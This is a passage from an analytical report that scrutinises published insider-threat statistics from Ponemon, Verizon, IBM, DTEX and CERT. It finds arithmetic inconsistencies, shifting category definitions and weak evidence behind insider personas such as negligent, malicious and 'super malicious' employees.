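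The published results don't look much like this, however. In Ponemon Institute's 2020 edition, annual costs ranged from $0.43 million to $26.99 million, with a median of $10.80 million and a mean of $11.45 million. A few inflated bad months would have pulled the mean well above the median, and the highest figure corresponds to only about $2.1 million in four weeks. Interviewees may have described a typical month instead of adding up what they had spent, or the limits on the number lines may have discouraged very large answers. Either would protect the average from the error in the example but leave the study with little information about rare, very expensive incidents.

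Four weeks is also a short time to observe the rarer types of incident. The 2020 edition reports 3.2 credential thefts per organisation per year, or about one every 16 weeks. If the thefts happened at random, nearly 80% of organisations would have had none in their four weeks. Ponemon still gives the average cost of a credential theft as $871,686, and it doesn't explain how it matches four weeks of spending to a year of incidents.

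### Types chosen before the first interview

The institute's founder, Larry Ponemon (2016), presented the three types in *The price of the insider threat* as the study's definition of an insider threat, not as a result of the interviews. According to *New Study Reveals Costly Effects Of Insider Threats On The Enterprise* (2016), an announcement by the first sponsor, Dtex Systems, insider threats had historically been defined as malicious or criminal, and the research "broadens that scope" to three types. By the derivation test, someone devised this scheme first and then filled it with cases. The interviews could not have produced a fourth type because interviewees had no category for one.

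Sponsors also helped choose the study's questions. Ponemon's list of research steps for 2020 includes working sessions with the sponsors, IBM and the monitoring company ObserveIT, "to establish areas of inquiry". These sessions did not create the types, which were already four years old. The sponsors had a more obvious interest in the questions about security products than in the types.

Those questions produce some of the study's weakest numbers. In 2020 Ponemon estimated the savings from each of ten tools and activities, from $1.9 million for data loss prevention to $3.4 million for software that analyses users' behaviour. The ten savings add up to $27.1 million, more than twice the average organisation's entire insider cost of $11.45 million, so they must overlap heavily. Companies that buy one of these tools probably own several others, so the difference between companies with and without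 a tool also includes the effects of everything else those companies do.

The estimates also change a lot over time. In 2016, Dtex reported that user training saved $0.3 million and grouped it with "legacy" solutions that newer products outperformed. By 2023, the estimated saving from training was $5.4 million, second only to tools that control privileged accounts.

The download page for Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) says the return on insider risk programmes is "now proven". The evidence is that organisations with a programme say they avoided an average of seven incidents and $8.2 million in costs. Seven incidents of the most expensive type in the same study would have cost $5.9 million. The avoided incidents might have been unusually serious, but the estimates come from people whose organisations had already paid for the programme, and nobody can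 check what an incident that didn't happen would have cost.

The fixed types also don't separate Gartner's collaborator from other malicious insiders. In a separate question in the 2022 edition, 18% of respondents said their incidents included an insider working with a malicious outsider.

### The 2026 figures

Ponemon Institute's 2026 edition covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. The last column of the table below is calculated from those two totals and the published shares.

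| Type | Share of incidents | Cost per incident | Annual cost | Published incidents per organisation | Incidents per organisation from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 53% | $747,107 | $10.3 million | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Malicious insider | 27% | $742,125 | $4.7 million | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Credential theft | 20% | $842,462 | $4.5 million | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| All types | 100% | | $19.5 million | 25.4 | 21.2 |

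The last two columns should match. DTEX, the sponsor, also gives the average as 25.4 incidents per organisation, but 7,490 ÷ 354 is about 21.2. Ponemon calculates annual costs by multiplying the higher averages by the cost per incident. With the lower averages, the headline total would be $16.2 million instead of $19.5 million.

Neither Ponemon nor DTEX explains the gap in its public summaries. One possibility is that each average leaves out organisations that had no incident of that type, so that 5.3 is the average among organisations with at least one credential theft. That would be a normal way to calculate an average, but the three averages couldn't then be added together to describe a typical organisation. The published shares don't settle the matter either, since the averages imply that 25% of incidents were malicious (6.3 ÷ 25.4) and the published share is 27%.

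The full 2022 report has the same problem. It lists 1,247 credential thefts at 278 companies, or 4.5 per company, but gives the average as 5.7 without explanation. One of Ponemon's main findings that year was that credential thefts per company had almost doubled from 3.2 in 2020, but an average of 4.5 would make the increase about 40%. The 2020 edition has no such mismatch, as its 4,716 incidents at 204 organisations work out to 23.1 each, which equals the sum of its three averages.

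Another problem is that Ponemon's overall averages give each type of incident equal weight, however common it is. The 2020 edition reports an average cost of $644,852 per incident, which is the mean of the average costs of the three types. Weighted by the number of incidents, the average falls to about $490,000, because most incidents were negligent and these were the least expensive.

Some published descriptions of the 2026 results are also wrong. Ponemon's summary gives $4.7 million as the average cost "per malicious or criminal incidents", but that is the cost of all such incidents over a year. The error is easy to miss because IBM's separate study of data breaches has a similar figure for a single incident. Carrier Management (2026) reports IBM's average for a breach by a malicious insider as $4.92 million, nearly seven times Ponemon's $742,125 per incident. The two studies probably count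 different things, since Ponemon includes any incident that damages core data, networks or systems and IBM counts only data breaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* (2026) mistakes shares of incidents for shares of money lost. It attributes 27% of losses to malicious insiders, but their $4.7 million is 24% of the $19.5 million total.

### Why negligence became as expensive as malice

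In 2020 a malicious incident cost about two and a half times as much as a negligent one, but in 2026 the two cost almost the same. The table below covers all seven editions of the Ponemon study, using the figures as first published where they are available. The number of incidents per organisation is calculated from the totals.

| Edition | Organisations | Incidents per organisation | Negligent / malicious / credential theft | Cost of a negligent incident | Cost of a malicious incident | Cost of a credential theft |
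|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 | 16.2 | 68% / 22% / 10% | $206,933 | $347,130 | $493,093 |
| 2018 | 159 | 20.6 | 64% / 23% / 13% | $283,281 | $607,745 | $648,845 |
| 2020 | 204 | 23.1 | 63% / 23% / 14% | $307,111 | $755,760 | $871,686 |
| 2022 | 278 | 24.5 | 56% / 26% / 18% | $484,931 | $648,062 | $804,997 |
| 2023 | 309 | 23.8 | 55% / 25% / 20% | about $505,000 | $701,500 | $679,621 |
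| 2025 | 349 | 22.5 | 55% / 25% / 20% | – | – | $779,707 |
| 2026 | 354 | 21.2 | 53% / 27% / 20% | $747,107 | $742,125 | $842,462 |

The 2023 cost of negligence is an estimate. It assumes that Ponemon again gave the three types equal weight in the overall average.

Negligent incidents account for nearly all the change in costs since 2020. The cost of a negligent incident rose by 143%, while the cost of a malicious one fell by 2%. General inflation can't explain this difference, because it would have raised both.

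The detailed costs in the 2022 report show how the first part of the rise happened. Between 2020 and 2022, the reported cost of investigating a negligent incident rose from $49,441 to $121,511, and the cost of containing it rose from $75,903 to $151,311. In 2022 the same costs for a malicious incident were $126,545 and $149,814. Companies were apparently spending about as much to investigate and contain negligent incidents as malicious ones. This is plausible, because a security team often doesn't know which kind it is dealing with until the investigation is over. As companies investigate more alerts thoroughly, the costs should converge.

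About 90% of the remaining gap in 2022 came from repair, which supposedly cost $12,611 after a negligent incident and $159,636 after a malicious one. The smaller number is strange because repair after a negligent incident had cost $67,036 two years earlier, and every other activity connected with negligence had since become more expensive. If repair had cost the same for both types, the total costs of negligent and malicious incidents would have been within 3% of each other by 2022.

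DTEX has a different explanation, which is that employees are using AI tools without permission. According to DTEX (2026), Ponemon asked DTEX's investigators to examine whether rising negligence was linked to AI. They found employees who meant no harm but moved fast and used tools outside approved limits. Help Net Security reports that staff pasted source code and strategic plans into public chatbots, and that AI assistants produced transcripts of sensitive meetings. Unauthorized AI use may well have added to costs recently. But it can't explain the increase between the 2020 and 2022 editions, which was about 40% of the total rise, because interviews for the 2022 edition ended in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

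The written definition of negligence has hardly changed. Ponemon gave the same examples in 2022, 2023 and 2026: unsecured devices, ignored policies and forgotten updates. But the group of people applying the definition has grown. Ponemon interviewed 1,075 people for the 2023 edition, about 3.5 per organisation, and 8,306 for the 2025 edition, about 24 per organisation. The public summaries don't describe the additional people's roles. A group of 24 probably includes more junior staff, who might classify incidents differently or remember more small ones.

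The mix of organisations may have changed too. Health and pharmaceutical companies had average costs of $11.86 million in 2022, well below the overall average, but in 2026 they had the highest of any industry, at $28.8 million. Only 6% of the 2022 sample, or about 17 companies, came from that industry, so a few new participants could have changed its average considerably. Ponemon deliberately keeps no code that would identify companies from one edition to the next, so nobody can check whether negligence became more expensive at any one of them.

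Ponemon has also altered earlier results. The 2022 report gives the 2020 cost of a negligent incident as $317,111, but the seven activity costs in the 2020 edition add up to $307,111, so the later number is almost certainly a typing error. The higher figure raised the 2020 total from $11.45 million to $11.6 million, and the *2025 Ponemon Insider Threat Report* (Ponemon Institute, 2025) repeats that total in its trend line. *While negligence causes the most breaches, insiders do the most damage* (Ponemon, 2018) put the cost of a credential theft at $648,845, but the 2022 report gives $672,112 for the same year. Two numbers also seem to have been swapped in *The Security Risk Organizations Should Not Ignore* (Ponemon Institute, 2025). It gives the annual cost of malicious insiders as $3.7 million and of credential theft as $4.8 million, but 4.8 thefts at $779,707 each come to $3.7 million.

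These errors are too small to explain the rise in the cost of negligence. The rise most likely comes from a combination of more thorough investigations and a different set of respondents. The study can't show how much each contributed, and it provides little evidence that employees' mistakes have become two and a half times as harmful.

The totals also don't support Ponemon's statement in 2026 that insider incidents are becoming more frequent. The number of incidents per organisation has fallen in every edition since 2022. Ponemon points out that 68% of organisations had more than 20 incidents, up from 57% in the previous edition, but the share was 71% in the 2023 edition.

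### From the thief to the person deceived

The third type was originally the credential thief, an outsider. The sponsor has called this type "outsmarted employees" since at least DTEX Systems' *Global Cybersecurity Study* (2023), the announcement of that year's results. DTEX Systems' *Ponemon Cybersecurity Report* (2025) attributes 20% of incidents to "outsmarted insiders". The renamed type resembles MITRE's outsmarted insider, which MITRE's researchers separate from the negligent insider for behavioural reasons.

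Ponemon's own summaries continued to refer to credential thieves. DTEX's 2023 announcement quotes Ponemon's founder on employees who are "negligent, outsmarted or malicious", but in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, he writes about the credential thief and what the thief intends (Ponemon, 2026).

The two names don't cover the same incidents. The Ubiquiti staff who sent money to fraudsters were outsmarted, but the fraud didn't depend on anyone stealing their logins. An employee whose reused password leaks from another company has lost a credential, though nobody deceived her. If Ponemon had started counting all outsmarted employees in 2023, the third type would probably have grown sharply, but its share only went from 18% to 20% and has stayed there. It seems that DTEX renamed the category and Ponemon kept counting much as before. Ponemon still compares the third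 type's numbers across editions as a single series.

The new name usefully directs attention to someone the employer can train, warn or protect. It also supports an argument about budgets. DTEX reported in 2023 that organisations spent 8.2% of their IT security budgets on insider risk and the rest on external threats. Rajan Koo, by then the company's chief technology officer, called this a misunderstanding, saying that people inside the organisation were the leading cause of all data breaches, "including the socially engineered", meaning those that involve manipulating people, for example by phishing. If companies treat phishing as something that happens to an outsmarted insider rather than something a thief does, protection against it belongs in the insider-risk budget, from which they buy DTEX's products, instead of the budget for external threats.

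The same announcement also treats phishing as an external threat, reporting that 53% of organisations named social engineering, including phishing, as a leading cause of "non-insider" attacks. A phishing email could therefore count as an insider incident or an outside attack, and the announcement gives no rule for deciding which.

DTEX and Ponemon break down one of the 2023 results differently. Both say that 75% of respondents considered a non-malicious insider the most likely cause of insider risk. DTEX splits this into 55% for negligent or mistaken insiders and 20% for outsmarted ones. Ponemon Institute's *Cost Of Insider Risks Global Report* (2023) splits it into 15% for negligent insiders, 35% for mistaken ones and 25% for outsmarted ones. Ponemon's version is more believable because it matches answers to a question about opinions, while DTEX's numbers are the shares of incidents in the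 study.

In Ponemon's version, when respondents could choose between carelessness and a genuine mistake, more than twice as many chose the mistake. They were giving opinions about likely causes, not classifying incidents. Still, their answers suggest that "negligence" is a poor name for a category that covers more than half of all incidents, and that many of the people in it did not knowingly break any rules.

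### What a "not scientific" sample can show

In its section on limitations, the 2022 report states that margins of error don't apply to the data because "our sampling methods are not scientific". The 2020 edition has the same warning. Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, did not test whether those that declined were different, and believes that its sample leans towards companies with mature security programmes. Such companies probably notice and record more minor incidents than others. The same section nevertheless calls the sample "representative". It also says that 159 companies completed the process, but that is the 2018 figure, and the 2022 sample had 278.

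Small differences between editions therefore mean very little. The malicious share rose from 25% to 27% in 2026, and there is no way to tell whether this reflects a change in behaviour or a different group of companies.

The ranking of the three types by number of incidents is much more reliable. Negligence came first, malice second and credential theft third in all seven editions, even though sponsors changed and samples ranged from 54 to 354 organisations. The 2020 and 2022 editions found the same order in each of the four regions they covered. Even in 2026, when the gap was narrowest, organisations recorded about twice as many negligent incidents as malicious ones. None of the arithmetic problems is nearly large enough to reverse this order. However, the ranking covers only recorded incidents, and many malicious insiders may be undetected, since Ponemon itself describes them as harder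 to detect than outside attackers.

The study is also a reasonable record of what security staff think. In 2022, 55% of respondents were most concerned about a hacker stealing an employee's credentials and 21% about a careless employee, although they had recorded three times as many careless incidents as credential thefts. They may have been thinking of cost, since credential theft was the most expensive type of incident that year. A persona scheme that ranked insiders only by how often they cause incidents would give these respondents the wrong priorities.

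### A survey that includes organisations without incidents

A 2025 survey of 883 people by the security company Fortinet and the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders is a useful comparison because, unlike Ponemon's, it included organisations that hadn't had an incident. TechNadu's *Insider Risk Report Reveals Widespread Data Loss, Insider Incidents Plague Organizations* (2025) reports that 77% of organisations had lost data because of an insider at least once in the previous 18 months. The two surveys define incidents differently and cover different periods, so this figure gives only a rough idea of how much Ponemon's entry condition matters. If the remaining 23% had no insider costs at all, Ponemon's average of $19.5 million would fall to about $15 million across all organisations.

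Fortinet attributes 62% of incidents to negligent or compromised users and 16% to confirmed malicious ones. Ponemon's 2026 edition attributes 73% to negligence and credential theft together and 27% to malicious insiders. Both surveys therefore find that malicious insiders cause a minority of recorded incidents. The remaining 22% of Fortinet's incidents are in neither group, so the malicious share could be anywhere from 16% to 38%. Ponemon's 27% is near the middle of that range. Ponemon's method has no category for undecided cases, so its interviewees have to assign a type even when they don't know what the employee intended.

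The costs are harder to compare. Almost half of the organisations in Fortinet's survey lost between $1 million and $10 million in their most significant insider incident, which is more than Ponemon's average for any type. The two findings are consistent, since an organisation's worst incident should cost more than its average one, but they show that an average reveals little about the incident a company most needs to prepare for.

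Fortinet's survey also casts doubt on whether respondents to any such survey can sort their own incidents accurately. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations said they could not see how users interact with sensitive data on their devices, in the cloud and in generative AI services. Such a company might know that a file had leaked but would have trouble finding out whether the employee responsible was careless, deceived or stealing.

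## Investigators' caseloads and breach records

People who investigate a breach have logs, devices and sometimes a confession, so they should know more about what an insider did than a survey respondent does. Three companies that describe insiders as named types also publish findings from such investigations. Verizon keeps a database of breaches from many contributors, IBM has reviewed cases its own responders handled, and DTEX reports on investigations at companies that use its monitoring software. Only DTEX reports what share of its cases involved a particular persona.

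### Verizon's scenarios and its statistics

The statistics in Verizon's 2019 insider report come from a database in which analysts record who acted, what they did, what they affected and, if they can tell, why. Verizon introduces the report's five personas, however, as scenarios from its *Data Breach Digest*, a collection of stories from its investigators' work. Four of the five had appeared before, classified by type of attack instead of type of person. Most had technical names: the careless worker was a "web app attack", the inside agent a "USB infection" and the feckless third party a "supply-chain reaction".

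Verizon doesn't say how it chose the five personas or how many incidents belong to each. It nevertheless says in the executive summary that most organisations have such people. The stories often fit their labels poorly.

| Persona | What happened | Why the label is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Careless worker | A consultancy rushed a recruitment website online with outdated software, and an attacker took applicants' personal data | An outsider committed the theft |
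| Inside agent | A stranger paid cleaners to plug USB drives into office computers | The cleaners worked for a contractor and did not understand the damage they could do |
| Disgruntled employee | An IT administrator, angry about a reorganisation, scheduled mass deletions and downloaded confidential files | He wanted the files to help him get his next job, which is personal gain |
| Malicious insider | An employee photographed customers' banking data on a screen | The employee's partner had a record of selling stolen card data, so this could be an inside agent |
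| Feckless third party | A customer's servers kept contacting an unknown address in Southeast Asia | The address was the vendor's own, and the investigators found no wrongdoing |

At most two of these five cases could be among the breaches behind Verizon's figures on insiders' motives, which cover only deliberate misuse that led to a confirmed disclosure of data. An outsider carried out the first attack, investigators stopped the cleaners' scheme before any data left, and the fifth case involved no misuse. Only the administrator's and photographer's cases remain, and Verizon leaves open whether the photographs amounted to a breach. The scenarios therefore don't illustrate the statistics, and nobody could have derived the personas from those figures.

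### People who do it for fun

The motive figures come from 201 breaches in the 2018 edition of Verizon's annual breach report. Financial gain was a motive in 47.8% of them, fun in 23.4% and espionage in 14.4%. That edition lists 276 misuse breaches, so about a quarter had no recorded motive. It also lists 10,637 misuse incidents, most of which did not lead to a confirmed disclosure, so the percentages describe fewer than 2% of the misuse incidents.

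These limits are easy to lose. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that insiders caused 20% of incidents and 15% of breaches, gave the three percentages as the reasons for "these threats", and then listed the five personas. A reader could easily conclude that nearly half of all insider incidents are the work of the malicious insider, who acts for personal gain. (Verizon's text does put misuse at nearly 15% of breaches, but its own counts, 276 of 2,216, give 12.5%.)

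The motives don't correspond to personas. Financial gain covers both the inside agent who takes a bribe and the malicious insider who sells data alone. Espionage isn't limited to inside agents either, because Verizon's definition includes taking data to a new employer or using it to start a rival company, which an employee can do without an outside partner. The nearest thing to a count of inside agents is in another part of the report, where Verizon states that someone influenced a person in 11.2% of misuse breaches and that more than 60% of those breaches involved bribery or solicitation. This would put bribed or solicited insiders at about 7% of misuse breaches, half the share for espionage.

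Fun is a harder motive to match to a persona. It accounts for about 47 of the 201 breaches, and Verizon's main example is a hospital worker who reads patients' records out of curiosity. This worker was not recruited, has no grudge and is employed by the hospital itself, which rules out three of the personas. The malicious insider acts for personal gain, which covers curiosity only if "gain" includes almost anything a person might want. That leaves the careless worker, a persona that covers people who break acceptable-use rules without malice. But "careless" is the wrong word for someone who looks up a neighbour's diagnosis, because they do it deliberately and may take care not to get caught.

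Reminders about handling data safely might help a careless worker, but a curious one already knows the rule and is more likely to respond to knowing that someone checks who opened which record. Nearly a quarter of the breaches with a known motive therefore fall under a persona whose name suggests the wrong response. Ideology and fear, two rarer motives on Verizon's list, have no obvious persona either.

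Snooping may also be less common outside healthcare than these figures suggest. Healthcare accounted for 46.4% of the misuse breaches, which Verizon attributes partly to the industry's duty to disclose them. A technology company usually has no such duty when an engineer reads a colleague's files out of curiosity, so the case is less likely to reach the database.

### The 2026 breach records

Verizon published its latest breach report, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, on 19 May 2026 (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). The report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Insiders took part in 12% of them, down from 18% a year earlier. Errors, such as sending data to the wrong recipient, caused 1,750 breaches, or 7.7%. Privilege misuse, the deliberate abuse of legitimate access, caused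 766, or 3.4%.

The shares of breaches involving errors and misuse have both fallen quickly. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) gives errors as 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, and misuse as 8%, 7% and 3%. This doesn't show that employees are behaving better, because Verizon has begun to collect data in bulk from large extortion campaigns and ransomware gangs, which adds many breaches by outsiders. If a database with 700 misuse breaches grew from 10,000 breaches to 20,000 in this way, the misuse share would halve from 7% to 3.5% without any change in what insiders did. Verizon also attributes part of the decline in misuse to changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect malicious insiders.

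The motives have changed even more. In the 2026 edition, convenience was a motive in 60% of misuse breaches, financial gain in 33%, espionage and grudges in 4% each, and fun in 2%. In the 2018 edition, if each breach had one motive, convenience and the three other motives together accounted for only about 14%, and financial gain, fun and espionage accounted for the rest. A different mix of contributors is a more likely explanation than hospital staff losing their curiosity in eight years, and it means that neither set of percentages is a reliable guide to how common each kind of insider is in a typical company.

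Verizon's example of a breach motivated by convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. This employee fits Gartner's "goof" category, which covers people who knowingly break a rule but mean no harm. The breach records therefore allow a rough check on IBM's claim that goofs cause almost 90% of insider incidents. If the 60% share for convenience applies to all 766 misuse breaches, about 460 had that motive.

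| Kind of breach | Number | Share of the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,750 | 70% |
| Misuse for convenience | about 460 | 18% |
| Other misuse | about 306 | 12% |

On these figures, goofs cause about 18% of insider breaches. The share comes close to 90% only if every honest mistake also counts as the work of a goof. The estimate is rough, because Verizon doesn't say how many of the 766 breaches had a known motive, and some errors probably began with a deliberate shortcut. It also leaves out incidents that exposed no data. But the estimate would have to be very far off for IBM's claim to hold under the strict definition.

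Details about the people involved are even scarcer. Verizon's chart of the jobs of people who misused their access is based on only 89 breaches. Ordinary users account for 54%, and developers, system administrators and managers also appear. In the 2019 report, the ten most common jobs included doctors, cashiers and developers, but not researchers. A scientist who took data would presumably count as an end user, a developer or "other", so the published charts can't show how often research staff cause breaches.

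The 2026 report also describes a group of insiders who fit the personas badly. North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, with local accomplices who host their laptops. Verizon estimates that they have used about 15,000 identities, and that a typical worker uses three to five at once. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though Verizon stresses the uncertainty and says only that there could be low thousands. Most of the known activity was aimed at earning wages for the regime, and some employers found these workers were among their best new recruits. Such a worker resembles a collaborator because a foreign state is involved, but may do nothing at work except the job. The harm is that the salary goes to the regime and that the worker could do damage later. Verizon adds that other researchers have found these workers applying for AI jobs too.

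### Why breach records and surveys disagree

Insiders account for 12% of all breaches in Verizon's records, and malicious employees alone account for about a quarter of insider incidents in Ponemon's surveys. These figures do not contradict each other, because Verizon's total also includes breaches by outsiders, who are responsible for most of them.

Ponemon and Verizon also treat deceived employees differently. Suppose a criminal sends an accountant a fake login page, obtains the password and copies the payroll file. Ponemon would count this as an insider incident involving credential theft. Verizon would record an external actor who used deception and then a stolen login. It would list the accountant as an *asset*, in the same field as servers and laptops, because the criminal's first target was a person. Verizon tracks unintentional human contributions like the accountant's through a separate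 measure, the "human element", which was present in 62% of the breaches. Counting deceived employees as insiders can therefore make the insider problem look five times as large in the same database.

Verizon's current definitions class former employees as external, whereas CISA's definition of an insider includes them. In Verizon's records, an engineer who copies files on her last day is an insider, but if she copies them a week later through an account the company forgot to disable, she is external.

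Verizon's analysts code actions, and a code for an action doesn't identify a kind of person. In the 2019 report, "data mishandling" included emailing files to a personal account to work over the weekend "(or something more sinister)", so the same code covers careless and malicious insiders. The number of actions also doesn't show how many people were responsible. One breach can involve several actions, actors and motives, which is why some of Verizon's percentages add up to more than 100%. Verizon's contributors report that a small group of employees often commits a large share of policy violations, and a hundred violations by one person are little evidence about the rest of the staff.

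Verizon has 2.3 breaches caused by error for each one caused by misuse, and Ponemon's 2026 edition has about two negligent incidents for each malicious one. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because the two sources classify some cases differently. An employee who emails files home for convenience would be negligent in Ponemon's survey but counts as *misuse* in Verizon's data. Moving those cases from misuse to error raises Verizon's ratio to about seven to one. The threshold for inclusion probably explains some of the resulting gap, since Verizon's figures here cover only confirmed disclosures of data, while Ponemon's interviewees also count other kinds of damage.

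### What IBM's investigators could not determine

IBM's incident responders work on cases that companies bring to them, often with incomplete evidence. IBM (2021) reviewed the suspected insider incidents that its security unit, X-Force, responded to from 2018 to 2020. It defined two types of insider, accidental and malicious, and excluded phishing and other deception of employees, so it left out most of the people Gartner calls pawns. IBM gives neither the total number of incidents nor the number of each type, so the review can't support any claim about which type is more common, including those in IBM's own articles.

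The review is unusually open about missing information.

| Question | Yes, or most common answer | Other known answers | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the company discover the incident? | Monitoring tool, 40% | A person reported it, 20%; system outage, 9% | 31% |
| Did the insider have privileged access to sensitive data? | 40% | No, 43% | 17% |
| Did the insider have administrative access to IT systems? | Yes or likely, 40% | None | 60% |

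IBM's chart shows more incidents caused by insiders without privileged access than by those with it, yet IBM says "the short answer is yes" to the question of whether insiders who cause incidents typically have such access. The unknown cases could make either group the larger one, so the data show only that privileged access is common among these insiders. Whether that is remarkable depends on how many employees have it, which IBM doesn't report. If 40% of staff can see sensitive data, we would expect them to cause 40% of incidents by chance.

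The figures on administrative access have a more serious problem. IBM reports that elevated access played a role in 100% of the incidents where the insider had it or probably had it. That total combines 80% in which it did and 20% in which it likely did. When a client had not disclosed the person's job, the analysts also inferred the level of access from the details of the incident. For example, they could reasonably conclude that someone who deleted server logs was an administrator. Such a case can't be evidence that administrators use their access to cause harm, because the analysts used the harm to identify the administrator. The chart also has no comparison group, since no incident has a definite "no".

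IBM's review is unclear about whether the 40% includes research staff, such as a scientist with access to a company's most valuable designs. It lists research positions as an example of privileged access, but a page later it describes the category as people in IT, human resources, finance, security or executive posts.

These gaps matter for personas because a person's intent is usually harder to establish than how an incident came to light or what systems they could use. If professional responders could not establish an insider's administrative access in 60% of cases, a security manager who sorts a year's incidents by intent from memory is probably guessing at some of them. IBM also believes that companies handle many insider incidents internally to avoid liability and embarrassment, so even a complete set of its cases would omit those.

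### DTEX's super malicious insider

The super malicious insider, which DTEX added to the usual three types, is the only persona here with a reported share of investigated cases. DTEX's *2022 Insider Risk Report* (2022) draws on "thousands of investigations at hundreds of customers" during 2021. The announcement defines these insiders as technically skilled, familiar with their employer's defences, and aware of what the detection tools and analysts can miss. DTEX attributes 32% of malicious insider incidents to them.

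The same announcement also gives 32% as the *increase* in the use of sophisticated techniques, and Help Net Security's *The rise of the super malicious insider* repeats that version. A DTEX infographic uses a third wording, that 32% of malicious incidents "included sophisticated insider techniques". This wording is probably closest to what the investigators counted, because they can observe a technique in a case file. The announcement and the infographic don't state how many malicious incidents there were, or how many techniques an insider must use to be given the label.

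Inferring the type of person from the technique used is a large step. DTEX's examples of techniques include burner email accounts, which people create for one purpose and then abandon, and the use of public information to conceal an identity. A salesperson with no understanding of the company's security can set up a burner account in two minutes and send it the customer list. A skilled engineer might take files openly on the last day of work because there is no longer any reason to hide. A count of techniques would include the salesperson and miss the engineer, even though DTEX (2022), in a later blog post, defines the persona by technical skill as well as the knowledge to evade detection.

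DTEX also reports that 96% of super malicious insiders avoided the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, and presents this as a sign of sophistication. But many of those techniques are ways to break in or gain extra privileges, which an employee who already has access to the files doesn't need. Avoiding the catalogue's techniques may therefore show only that the person was an insider.

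In 2022, BetaNews' *The rise of the 'super malicious' insider* quoted DTEX's Rajan Koo warning that monitoring tools were "actively being avoided or circumvented" by skilled insiders. Two years later, BetaNews' *Insider threats linked to nation states increase 70 percent* reported that nearly a third of the company's malicious insider investigations included unusual reconnaissance, such as repeated research into other people. Looking people up takes no special skill, so this doesn't show how many of those insiders fit the persona.

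### What a monitoring vendor can see

DTEX's investigators see only cases at companies that buy its software, and mainly behaviour that the software can record. In Verizon's scenario, a colleague heard an employee photographing customer data with a phone. Software that records computer activity would have shown only the employee looking at the data, which may have been part of the job. It would also not record someone memorising a result and describing it to a competitor.

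This selection particularly affects the 32% figure, because the persona consists of people who are good at hiding. If investigators caught 60% of ordinary malicious insiders but only 20% of super malicious ones, a 32% share of the cases found would correspond to about 59% of all malicious insiders. But customers may also refer difficult cases to DTEX and handle simple ones themselves, which would make concealment look more common than it is. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

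Growth figures have the same weakness. DTEX reported a 72% increase in "actionable" insider incidents between 2020 and 2021, compared this with a 44% increase in Ponemon's survey, and concluded that many incidents go unreported. That may be true, but a vendor's caseload also grows when it gains customers or when existing customers monitor more employees, and DTEX's infographic doesn't adjust for either.

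The caseload reverses the usual ranking of insiders. In DTEX's 2022 infographic, theft of intellectual property or data accounts for 42% of incidents, and unauthorised or accidental disclosure for 23%. Ponemon's survey for the same year classed 56% of incidents as negligent. A company has much more reason to investigate the possible theft of designs than a forgotten update, so investigations over-represent suspected theft, just as a survey of everything that security staff remember over-represents minor lapses. Both sources are accurate for their own cases, but a manager would prepare for different people depending on which source supplied the mix of personas.

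The industry figures are more relevant to AI developers. Technology companies made up 8% of the organisations in the 2022 report but 33% of super malicious incidents. For critical infrastructure, the shares were almost equal, at 22% and 24%. Technology companies' share of incidents may be higher because they employ more people who know how to conceal what they do, watch source code more closely than other customers watch their own secrets, or have more employees per company. TMCnet (2024) reported that the technology sector, including AI and semiconductor companies, accounted for 41% of intellectual property theft in the 2024 edition, which covers more than 1,300 investigations. This is reasonable evidence that such theft is a real problem in the sector, but not that the thieves form a distinct type.

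DTEX also published a 2023 edition, based on investigations during 2022, and announced it in *Layoffs Fuel 35% Increase in Data Theft by Departing Employees* (2023). The 2024 edition appears to be the latest separate report of this kind. More recently, DTEX's investigators have contributed findings to the Ponemon survey, for which they examined the link between negligence and AI use. DTEX also contributed to Verizon's 2026 report and is one of its research partners. When a survey, a breach database and a vendor's caseload all point to the same kind of insider, they may therefore be relying partly on the same investigators.

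## Case files coded by researchers

Researchers can use court records to build insider types from incidents that investigators have already examined in detail. CERT, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected such cases since 2001. Its researchers mostly classify crimes rather than people, but they have also described two types of people who steal intellectual property (IP). Their files are a good way to test the distinction in Gartner's four personas between the collaborator, who works with an outsider, and the lone wolf, who does not.

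### How CERT built its collection

The collection began as a joint project with the US Secret Service. *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) describes how the researchers searched news databases, court databases and Secret Service files for cases between 1996 and 2002. They found 149 cases in 12 of the 13 sectors that the US government then classed as critical infrastructure. They traced each case back from the moment of harm to when the insider first had the idea. They read police reports, court records and, where available, mental health records, and interviewed people when they could.

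Some of these cases are hard to match to a persona. An employee of a telecommunications company created a crisis so that he could impress a new supervisor by resolving it. He used a contractor's badge to enter the control centre, shut down the system that supplies callers' addresses to the emergency services, and stole 55 backup tapes. He is a lone wolf in Gartner's scheme because no outsider influenced him, though he has little in common with Edward Snowden.

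By 2012 the database held more than 700 cases. Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues (2012), in *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, analysed the 371 in which a court had found the insider guilty. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in the seventh edition of the same guide, reported over 3,000 incidents that ended in a conviction or a finding of civil liability. Their charts use fewer cases, and the chart of victims' industries uses 1,515. Of these, 28% were in finance and insurance, 20% in public administration, 9% in manufacturing, 6.5% in information technology and 2% in education. The collection therefore has much more evidence about banks and government offices than about laboratories.

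### Three crimes with different patterns

CERT originally studied its cases by industry. The second edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) added an analysis by type of activity: fraud, theft of confidential information, and sabotage. In the 2012 definitions, sabotage is using IT to direct specific harm at an organisation or person. Theft of intellectual property is using IT to steal it from the organisation. Fraud is changing an organisation's data without authorisation for personal gain, or stealing information that leads to an identity crime.

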